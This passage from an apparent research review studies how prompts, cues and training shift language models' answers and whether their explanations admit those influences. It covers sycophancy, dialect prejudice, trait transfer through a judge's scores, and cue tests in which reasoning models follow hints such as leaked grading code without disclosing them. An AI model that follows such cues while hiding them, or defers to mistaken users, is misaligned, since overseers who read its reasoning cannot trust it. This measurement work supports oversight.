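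One experiment is evidence that models partly use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to defer to users and to other sources. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported agreement with a mistaken user. The models then flipped less often and their log odds moved less toward the user's answer, while general performance hardly changed. They also responded less to experts, textbooks and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with such sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with new examples.

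A training experiment in BASIL supports the same conclusion. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent probability estimates. The extra weight the model gave to the user over a stranger then fell from 1.163 to 0.120, largely because the weight it gave to the stranger rose from −0.042 to 0.657.

A model that seldom adopts anyone's suggestions can therefore get a low sycophancy score. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. When the suggestions came from credible sources, they adopted 27 and 98 percent. Opus was much harder to mislead, but it also distinguished less between a bare opinion and a reliable source. These figures count answers, so Opus may simply have held its initial answers more firmly, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Log odds could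 test this, but the study has them only for the open-weight models.

### Change of mind after advice of known quality

If a prompt states how reliable an adviser is, we can calculate how much the advice should change a model's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to test Gemma 3 12B, after rescaling its logits to improve calibration. The model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, and answered again. The researchers measured its confidence both times from the logits of the option letters. In half of the trials, they replaced the first answer with "xx" so that the model could not see it when answering again.

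When a question has two options and an adviser disagrees with an ideal reasoner's answer, the reasoner subtracts the log odds of the adviser's accuracy from the log odds of its own answer. For example, if the reasoner is 80 percent confident (log odds of 1.39) and the adviser is right 70 percent of the time (0.85), the difference is 0.54, so the reasoner's confidence falls to 63 percent. It switches only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own initial confidence. Gemma switched much more readily when it could not see its first answer.

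| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet their advice could overturn any answer held with confidence below about 0.77. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice changed confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.10 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues take this imbalance as evidence against simple sycophancy, which they would expect to exaggerate the effects of both kinds of advice. Part of the effect may come from the option letter appearing in the prompt, since the neutral advice contained "xx" instead of a letter.

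Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect, raising its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average and cutting the rate of switching after opposing advice from 85.0 to 39.2 percent. This resistance disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. A researcher who tests user objections in a continuing conversation is therefore measuring the combined influence of the objection and the model's earlier reply.

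In these experiments, the model's initial probabilities predicted which answers the advice was likely to overturn. At each level of accuracy, the rate of switching fell steeply as initial confidence passed the threshold. The conditions were favorable, because the researchers read the letter at the position where the model gave its answer, and the advice had a large effect.

### Dialect

To detect a dialect's influence on a model, researchers have to compare the prompt with a translation into another dialect, because they can't remove the dialect by deleting a sentence. Sociolinguists use a similar method with people. In the matched guise technique, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

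Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a version of each in Standardized American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and read the probability of adjectives as the next word. The association between an adjective x and the dialect is

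q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln[p(x | African American text i) / p(x | Standardized text i)]

where n is the number of pairs. A positive value means that the model finds the adjective more likely after the African American version. Common adjectives gain no advantage, because a word's general probability cancels in the ratio, just as a fixed letter preference cancels when two prompts share an option order.

The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy", in slightly different orders. For GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named Black people instead of using the dialect, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". GPT-4's adjectives for the named group therefore did not predict its adjectives for someone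 who wrote in the dialect.

Training on human preferences seemed to widen this gap. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training. When the prompt named the group, the strength of old racial stereotypes fell from 0.135 in GPT-3 to −0.119 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt used only dialect, it went from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also posed imaginary trials in which a text by the defendant was the only evidence. They divided the probability of each verdict by its probability in a prompt without the text, and counted the verdict with the larger result. Averaged over models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent for African American English and 62.1 percent for Standardized English, and the rate of death sentences for murder was 27.7 against 22.8 percent. These figures show that dialect could change which of two words the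 method selected, but they don't measure how often the models would convict in written replies. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI's interface did not return enough probabilities to include GPT-4 in every analysis.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, shows that the bias persisted in later models. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they scored the Standardized version higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones. Most differences were small to moderate, and the difference for "articulate" was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations.

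Showing the two versions side by side made the differences larger, by an average of 52 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This is a problem for employers who use models to rank applicants, because ranking puts texts side by side. Other Llama models did not consistently show the increase unless the prompt also named the dialects. Naming them increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but their explicit prompts named a racial group and included no text in dialect, whereas these prompts named a dialect and included text written in it.

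Two tweets often received the same rating because the scale had only five points. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of each rating, using the same average log ratio as Hofmann and colleagues. For Llama 3.1 8B, a politeness rating of 2 had an average log ratio of 0.62, so it was typically 1.9 times as likely for the African American version of a tweet. On traits such as intelligence, the probabilities differed even where the final ratings were similar. A researcher has to look at all five ratings to find the direction of such a difference, because a rating of 3 can gain probability from lower or higher ratings.

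Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give the African American version of a tweet the rating it had given the Standardized one. This reduced the differences for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but increased them for eight of the twelve when it rated the two versions side by side. A shift measured in one format was therefore a poor guide to the other, even for the same model and texts. None of the three main models is among the strongest of late 2026, so how much dialect still affects the ratings of those models remains to be measured.

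### Verdicts from users, other systems and tools

Automated systems often give a model another program's conclusion along with the material to judge. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested how such outside verdicts affect eight typed-decision models and five general models. The 5,323 tasks involved images, such as deciding whether a product had a defect or a robot had succeeded. The added verdict was correct or incorrect, and the prompt attributed it to an earlier system, a user or a tool.

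The source of the verdict mattered, as it did for Shapira and colleagues. In the typed-decision models, an incorrect verdict overturned 13.4 percent of correct answers when it came from an earlier system, 17.2 percent when it came from a user, 20.9 percent when the user was emphatic, and 29.1 percent when it came from a tool. The share of mistakes corrected after a correct verdict rose in the same order, from 34.0 percent for an earlier system to 59.2 percent for a tool. The models that benefited most from correct verdicts were also the easiest to mislead. Qwen3.5-4B corrected 91.9 percent of its mistakes after a correct tool verdict and abandoned 76.6 percent of its correct answers after an incorrect one. For d1-3B, a small typed-decision model, the figures were 28.2 and 9.5 percent.

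Li, Wang and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the original answer changed when the decision stayed the same. The table gives the average absolute change, in percentage points, and the share of cases where the probability changed by at least 10 points.

| Change to the prompt | Typed-decision models, average | Typed-decision models, 10 points or more | General models, average | General models, 10 points or more |
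|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect outside verdict | 8.9 | 31.6% | 15.8 | 50.8% |
| False description of the image | 9.0 | 32.1% | 11.0 | 38.7% |
| Correct outside verdict | 7.5 | 25.7% | 10.5 | 34.7% |
| Options reordered | 5.1 | 15.6% | 8.2 | 28.9% |
| One irrelevant record added | 4.9 | 14.6% | 7.2 | 26.1% |
| New option labels | 2.9 | 6.6% | 7.2 | 25.8% |

In typed-decision models, an incorrect verdict moved the original answer's probability by 8.9 points on average, but an irrelevant record alone moved it by 4.9, so not all of that shift is due to the verdict's content. The direction of the shift is better evidence that the content had an effect. An incorrect verdict raised the probability of the wrong answer it named by 7.5 points in typed-decision models and 14.3 in general ones, again counting only decisions that did not change.

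The kinds of change that moved the probabilities more also tended to change more answers. In the typed-decision models, new labels moved the probabilities least and changed the fewest answers (5.9 percent), while false claims moved them most and overturned correct answers most often. Whether a verdict overturns a particular answer still depends on how far that answer was originally ahead of the alternatives.

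Accuracy was a poor indicator of influence by comparison. As mentioned earlier, reordering the options changed 24.19 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points because nearly as many changes helped as hurt.

Asking the models about a false claim on its own did not reliably predict whether it would affect their other answers either. The typed-decision models rejected 86.5 percent of the false image descriptions when asked only about the description. When the same claim appeared as background in a task, they made errors in 21.5 percent of the cases where they had rejected it and 55.0 percent of the cases where they had accepted it. Instructing them to look at the image first reduced the 21.5 percent error rate to 14.7 percent. A claim can therefore affect a model's answer to another question even when the model assigns the claim a low probability.

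### Traits passed on through a judge's scores

The influence can also come from training, and researchers then compare two trained copies of a model instead of two prompts. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data that contain no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether this can happen when the only link between two models is a score.

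The student, Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that the researchers had made to prefer one animal, such as elephants, through an instruction or extra training. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the student more likely to produce lists that scored higher than its other attempts. The student received no text from the judge, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

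Each training run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. The pairing is essential because training also changed the names' probabilities for many reasons other than the judge's preference. These changes, shared by both runs, varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the preference, so comparing one student before and after training would mostly have measured the shared changes.

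After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared the probabilities of the two animal names inside fixed sentences about preferences. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. Two failed a validity check, and 18 of the other 46 showed an established shift toward the judge's animal. For two of those 18, they also trained the students on the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The shift disappeared, which is strong evidence that the judge's preference caused it.

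The shifts were very small: the largest was 0.16 in log odds, enough to move an even choice between two animals to 54% against 46%. Kim and Choi sampled the students' answers in twelve combinations, and the choice of animal changed in two, by less than one percentage point each. One of the two was not among the 18 with an established shift. After allowing for twelve tests, both changes could easily be due to chance.

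The size of the shift only partly explains why it so seldom reached the answers. In Llama with number lists and an instructed judge, the sloth–lemur pair had twice the shift of the warbler–slug pair, but only the warbler–slug pair's sampled answers changed. A student that answers directly starts with a capitalized singular name, such as "Warbler". The shift extended to that form in the warbler–slug runs but not in the sloth–lemur runs, where the lowercase form moved in the opposite direction. These forms are different tokens, or sequences of tokens, and training can change their probabilities separately. A researcher who wants to predict answers from a name's probability should therefore measure the probability of the form the model would write, at the point where it would write it.

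Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student's preference shifted at some stage of training in seven of twelve combinations, although in two of those seven it ended up shifting away from the judge's preference. In four of the seven, the students' answers to forced choices or open questions shifted too. In one of the other three, Llama's initial preference between persuasive and neutral answers was more than 1 in log odds from even, so a small shift was unlikely to change which it chose.

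## Testing whether the model's explanation admits the influence

The comparisons above measure how strongly something influenced a model. To find out whether the influence was hidden, a researcher also has to check the model's explanation. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the factors that produced the answer. They usually test this by changing one such factor and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

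### Inserting words

The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the answer changes, the researcher checks whether the new explanation mentions the word. The model's unfaithfulness score is the share of these explanations that leave the word out.

Siegel and colleagues objected that the test doesn't count even a large shift in probability if the answer stays the same. They also objected that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The explanation would then include every inserted word, but a reader wouldn't learn which words mattered.

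Their alternative, the correlational counterfactual test, has four steps:

1. Read the answer distribution before and after inserting a word.
2. Compute the TVD between the two distributions.
3. Record whether the explanation written after the insertion mentions the word.
4. Repeat this for many words and compute the correlation between TVD and mention.

Because a word is either mentioned or not, the correlation simplifies to

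r = [(mean TVD of mentioned words − mean TVD of unmentioned words) / s] × √[m(1 − m)]

where s is the standard deviation of all the TVDs and m is the share of words mentioned. It is positive if the explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones. Here is an invented example with six words.

| Inserted word | TVD | Answer changes | Explanation mentions the word |
|---|---|---|---|
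| 1 | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.48 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.03 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.02 | yes | no |

The mean TVD is 0.43 for the mentioned words and 0.03 for the others. With s = 0.26 and m = 0.5, the correlation is 0.75. The older test would use only words 1 and 6 and give 50% unfaithfulness. If the model had repeated the question every time, the older test would give 0%, while the correlation would be undefined because there would be no unmentioned words.

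The first results came from Llama 2 base models, which were given 20 examples with human-written explanations to imitate. The table shows the results for the 70B model when it gave its answer before its explanation.

| Task | Unfaithfulness, older test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions with five options) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
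| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense?) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scored best on the older test and worst on the new one. Its explanations tended to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. The human examples for ECQA give reasons against each wrong option as well as for the right one, so the result may reflect the examples as much as the model.

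### Later results with instruction-tuned models

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 41 instruction-tuned and 34 base models, with 20,000 insertions per task. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and judged whether the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8 percent probability to "neutral", meaning that the text didn't settle the matter. When the building became a "greyish building", it gave 93.8 percent to "entailment". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish", the word that had changed its answer.

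The larger study also found that probabilities matter less to this test than the first paper had suggested. When TVD was replaced with a record of whether the answer changed, the resulting correlation explained 92 percent of the variation in the original score, compared with only 9 percent for the older test. Most of the improvement therefore came from also checking the uninfluential words, not from measuring the size of each shift. In the six-word example, the correlation based on answer changes is 0, but differences between the two correlations largely average out over thousands of random words, most of which hardly move the distribution. They might not average out for cues such as a user's opinion, which often produce moderate shifts.

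Another weakness of both correlations is that they depend on what share of the inserted words are influential. Suppose a model mentions 80% of the words that change its answer and 20% of the words that don't. If half of all inserted words change the answer, the correlation between answer changes and mentions is 0.60. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5 72B's answer, and at that rate the same mention rates would give a correlation of 0.17. A terser model that mentioned only 30% of the influential words and 1% of the others would score higher, at 0.29.

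Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a score called F-AUROC. They ask for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The score is the area under the curve. It doesn't depend on how common influential words are, and 0.5 means mentions don't help distinguish influential words from uninfluential ones. With one level of detail each, the two models above would score 0.80 and 0.65, which reverses their ranking.

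Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and all the measures of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the tasks. But these were common-sense tasks, where the explanation a person would find natural is often the true one. A capable model could score well by writing natural explanations, without any special access to its own reasons. The trend is therefore weak evidence about whether models admit influences that people would disapprove of, such as an applicant's gender.

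### Changing concepts instead of words

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influence of whole concepts, such as a job applicant's age or gender, rather than single adjectives. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations for the first version cited traits or skills in 85 percent of trials, age in 62 percent and gender in none.

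The method has a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed. The effect of a concept is the KL divergence between the answer distributions for the rewritten and original questions, averaged over the rewritten versions. For the gender swap, the KL divergence is 0.42 nats and the TVD is 0.44. The researchers then compute how often each concept appears in the explanations as an influence on the answer, and correlate the effects with those rates across the concepts in a question. In the nursing example, gender has a large effect but a rate of zero, which lowers the correlation.

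The method estimates the distributions from sampled answers, so it doesn't need token probabilities. To reduce the number of samples, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset. They also assume that each concept can change without affecting the others, which isn't always true. For example, changing an applicant's age from 54 to 26 makes thirty years of experience impossible.

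This approach can find two kinds of fault in an explanation. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it credits something that didn't. They identified these faults using a standardized gap between a concept's effect on the answer and the credit the explanation gave it. In Qwen3.5-27B's explanations for a sample of questions about social stereotypes, they counted 12 omitted concepts and 25 wrongly credited ones, so a test for omissions alone would have missed the more common fault.

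### Cue tests on reasoning models

People who monitor reasoning models for misconduct read the models' working, so they need to know whether it includes the influences that matter.

In a cue test, the researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a cue that names an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, another model judges whether the first model's reasoning discloses the cue's influence. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning discloses it.

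Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". DeepSeek-R1 disclosed this cue in 59 percent of the cases where it switched its answer. DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model but was not trained as a reasoning model, disclosed it in 7 percent. The judge counted a mention of the professor's opinion as disclosure only if the response also described its effect on the answer. When the user instead replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model's disclosure rate was close to zero.

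The best-known cue test comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which added six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU and the science test GPQA. The cues included a user's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue 25 percent of the time in this test, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

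Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models with similar cues that all named wrong answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Rates also varied by cue, with models disclosing a supposed earlier answer of their own in 35.5 percent of switches, a professor's opinion in 53.9 percent, and an answer obtained through unauthorized access in 79.4 percent.

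These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the average was 69.7 percent. A combination of keyword matching and three other models gave 82.6 percent for the same replies. The change moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place, at 68.3 percent, to first, at 98.9 percent. A ranking of models by disclosure therefore means little unless a second judge produces a similar ranking.

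Acknowledgment rates also depend on which text the researcher searches. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts referred to the cue, but only 28.6 percent of their final replies did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which used the same questions and models, found that reasoning and reply diverged in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a final reply may also be too short to contain any reasons. In either case, someone who sees only the reply would not learn about the cue, so researchers studying hidden influence have to state which text they mean.

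### Correcting for switches that happen by chance

Some answers would have switched without the cue. Chua and Evans found that randomness and sensitivity to wording changed about 1 to 5 percent of answers, while their cues switched 10 to 30 percent. A model can't truthfully report that a cue caused a switch when it did not, so chance switches make the disclosure rate too low. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that Luo and colleagues give as

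corrected rate = min(raw rate / α, 1)

Here α is meant to be the share of switches that the cue caused. To estimate it, we can assume that chance switches fall evenly over the options the model did not choose at first. Let p be the share of questions on which the answer switches to the named option, q the share on which it switches to any other option, and n the number of options. The switches counted in q are spread over n − 2 options, so about q/(n − 2) of the questions should reach the named option by chance. That gives

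α = 1 − q / [(n − 2)p]

Suppose 20% of answers to four-option questions switch to the named option and 8% switch to one of the two other options. Chance accounts for about 4 of the 20 percentage points, so α is 0.80. If the model disclosed the cue in 30% of the switches to the named option, the corrected disclosure rate would be 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%.

A researcher can also design the test so that the model rarely switches to the cue's answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) uses only cues for wrong answers, only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and only open-ended questions rather than multiple-choice ones. A model that could write anything is unlikely to give one particular wrong answer by chance. However, this design leaves out questions the model already got wrong, where answers tend to be easier to change.

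### The July 2026 replication

Anthropic's reports on several Claude models had described cue tests as uninformative because newer models seldom used the cues. In July 2026, Redwood Research repeated the test on ten Claude models and twenty others and found that all thirty still followed cues. Newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones that Chen and colleagues had tested, but much more often than Anthropic's reports implied. Some cues had much stronger effects than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a wrong answer because a user suggested it, but it followed a black square printed beside a wrong option on 24 percent of eligible questions. Leaked grading code influenced it most.

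All thirty models disclosed wrong cues more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from how the test treats chance, so not all of it is evidence that models acknowledge a cue mainly when it conflicts with their own reasoning.

A correct cue is used in the test only if the model got the question wrong without it, since the cue must name a different answer from the model's own. When Redwood Research asked such questions again without any cue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15 percent right and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31 percent. These chance switches are concentrated on the correct answer, which is the one the cue names, so switches to other options are very weak evidence of how many chance switches there are.

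Suppose that a correct cue raises the share of right answers on such questions from 15% to 50%, and that another 4% of answers switch to a different wrong option. The formula attributes only 2 of the 50 points to chance and gives an α of 0.96. But the cue accounts for 35 of the 50 points, so α should be 0.70. If the model discloses the cue in half of the switches the cue caused and in none of the others, the raw disclosure rate is 35%. The formula corrects this to 36.5%, but the true rate is 50%.

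Redwood Research checked for this by asking each initially wrong question five times without a cue and dropping the roughly 41 percent that the model answered correctly at least once. The median difference between wrong and correct cues then fell from 34 to 19 points, but it remained for every model. A separate check addressed the judge's requirement that the reasoning rely on the cue as well as mention it. Reliance is hard to judge when the cue is correct, because the model may mention the cue and then find a sound argument for the answer. Requiring only a mention reduced the difference to 21 points. The two checks were run separately, so the two effects together might explain more of the difference.

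There is also less evidence on correct cues, because strong models get few questions wrong. Most models contributed only 14 to 63 such questions from MMLU. For the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit a disclosure in the full text. The GPT-5.6 models were found to follow wrong cues often but rarely disclose them, and their true disclosure rate may therefore be higher.

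DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong cues far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and Redwood Research could not explain why. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies, the model's disclosure rate was much higher than the rate Chen and colleagues had reported, but it was close to their rate when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same replies. Much of the apparent improvement in disclosure since 2025 could therefore come from newer judges.

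### Does leaving out a cue make an explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) disputes the usual interpretation of cue tests. A model's answer comes from a vast number of small calculations, and a few paragraphs of text can't report all of them. An explanation that leaves out the professor's opinion may still describe other steps that contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the cue test shows only that such an explanation is incomplete.

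In another test, they took explanations that had failed the cue test and replaced each one entirely with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the explanation had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the cue. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. They also found that reasoning that never mentions the cue can still carry part of its effect, raising the probability of the option the cue named.

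They also argue that models often disclose a cue when given more attempts. They drew 128 replies to each question and, among those that gave the cued answer, estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would disclose the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for two small Llama models. When the cue was metadata or black squares, the chance hardly rose with k.

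This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance of at least one disclosure can't fall as k increases, and it must rise unless the model never discloses the cue. If a model mentioned the professor in 13% of its replies to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies would be 89%, but a user who reads one reply would usually see no mention. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the contrast between kinds of cue points to incompleteness, since random disclosure should increase similarly for all of them. But a disclosure rate near zero for metadata and black squares would produce the same flat lines. Also, by the paper's own check, only 36% of the disclosures the judge reported were real.

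Still, the basic distinction is sound, and a model can leave out a cue for reasons other than concealment. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that reasoning models often repeat parts of the prompt when they are stuck or need to refocus. They often answer ordinary multiple-choice questions in under 500 tokens, so they may have little need to restate a hint that is still in their context.

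The dispute is mainly about the word "unfaithful". Zaman and Srivastava accept that a cue test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and this report counts an influence as hidden if the model doesn't report it. A rejected job applicant gains little from an explanation that describes their skills accurately but leaves out the effect of their gender. But the omission of a cue doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is false, or that the model concealed anything on purpose.

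### What the full distribution adds

Cue tests leave out every question on which the answer stays the same, including Example 1, where the user's remark raised the probability of D from 0.10 to 0.30. This also makes models hard to compare. A model whose first choice usually has a large lead switches only on its least certain questions or after very strong cues, so its disclosure rate covers different cases from that of a model that switches easily. With answer distributions, a researcher can use all the questions and compare disclosure rates for shifts of similar size.

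Counting switches to the named option also misses cues that push the model away from it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, the prompt stated that a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option. This lowered that option's log odds by an average of 3.1 in a Qwen model, enough to reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.04. The drop was smaller in a Gemma model.

The two kinds of measurement can disagree about whether an explanation has improved. When Luo and colleagues told models to ignore any opinion the user expressed, Qwen3.5-9B's disclosure rate fell from 22.5 to 1.9 percent, which suggests a worse explanation, while the correlation between the effect of each part of the prompt (measured by TVD) and the credit it received rose from 0.27 to 0.48. Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern, although the intervals around these correlations are wide and overlap. A likely reason for the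 disagreement is that the instruction weakened the cue's effect, so there was less to disclose.

Distributions also offer a better correction for chance, because the control prompt shows directly how often the model would have chosen the named option anyway. If an option's probability is p(D) without the cue and p′(D) with it, then at least this share of the replies that choose D would have chosen something else without the cue:

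[p′(D) − p(D)] / p′(D)

In Example 1, this is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30, or 67%. For the correct cue discussed above, it is (0.50 − 0.15) / 0.50, or 0.70, which is the right α and requires no assumption about where chance switches fall. With a reasoning model, the probabilities would have to be estimated by repeatedly sampling complete replies.

We can now put a lower limit on hidden influence. Suppose that 40% of the replies choosing D in Example 1 mention the user's remark. The remark changed the answer in at least 67% of the D replies, so it changed the answer and went unmentioned in at least 27% of them, or 8% of all replies. The true figure could be higher, because some of the replies that mention the remark might have chosen D without it.

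The calculation can't identify which replies those are, because the model might have chosen D in any single reply without the remark. It also relies on a judge or a keyword search to find the mentions, so their errors affect the result. A keyword search for the remark would count "the user suggests D, but this is irrelevant" as a disclosure, even if the remark had decided the answer.

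## Reading the distribution while a model reasons

A reasoning model may write several thousand words before it answers, and a cue can affect any of them. The probability of the final answer letter shows little of this influence, because the letter mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text.

The uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes. If r stands for one complete reasoning text, the overall probability of D is

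p(D) = Σ p(r) × p(D | r)

where the sum runs over every text the model could write. Suppose 30% of these texts argue for D and 70% argue for B. A reading taken after any one of them will be close to 0 or 1 for D, and never close to 0.30.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows the effect in models that answer questions about images. A model answered a question, then reasoned and answered again several times with its earlier answers still in its context. Its first answer was noticeably uncertain, but after one round its answer probabilities were almost 1. On one test, wrong answers had higher probabilities when the reasoning had mentioned them more often. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise found only a low correlation between accuracy and the confidence of the final answer's tokens.

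### Forced answers

A forced answer is a distribution read by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once.

1. Let the model reason and answer as usual, and save the whole text.
2. Choose cut points, such as the end of each paragraph, including one before the first word of reasoning.
3. For each cut, send the question again with the reasoning up to that point, the marker that closes the reasoning, and the opening of an answer.
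4. Read the label probabilities at the next position, record the option mass and rescale.
5. Plot each option's probability against the position of the cut.

The invented figures below show what the plot can add. They give the average probability of D over many reasoning texts, with the user's remark left in the prompt at every cut.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
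| No cue, either model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| User suggests D, model 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| User suggests D, model 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Both models end up choosing D in 30% of their replies. The remark has its whole effect on model 1 before the reasoning starts, while most of its effect on model 2 develops as the model writes.

Averages can mislead, so it's worth plotting individual texts too. If the probability of D jumps early in half of the texts and late in the other half, the average rises in two smaller steps, although each text has only one jump.

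The method comes from the "early answering" test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues. They examined whether the answers of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model depended on its written reasoning or were already fixed before it. They sampled 100 reasoning texts for each question on eight multiple-choice tests, cut each text off after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for the "single, most likely answer". They counted how often this answer matched the one given after the complete text.

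The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra word problems, but in less than 10% on three school science tests. Averaged over the cuts, the forced answer differed from the final one about 44% of the time on the algebra problems, 12% on MMLU and 2% on the easiest science test.

How often reasoning changed the answers poorly predicted how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, forced answers differed from final ones about 26% of the time, the second-highest rate, yet reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Corrections and new errors can cancel out here, as they did when researchers relabeled the options.

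### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied forced answers to two much stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways of predicting the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from the first part of its reasoning:

- Forced answers, with the softmax applied to the four option letters.
- Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. These probes combined the activity at all the tokens so far.
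- A text reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw the question and the partial reasoning. It named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

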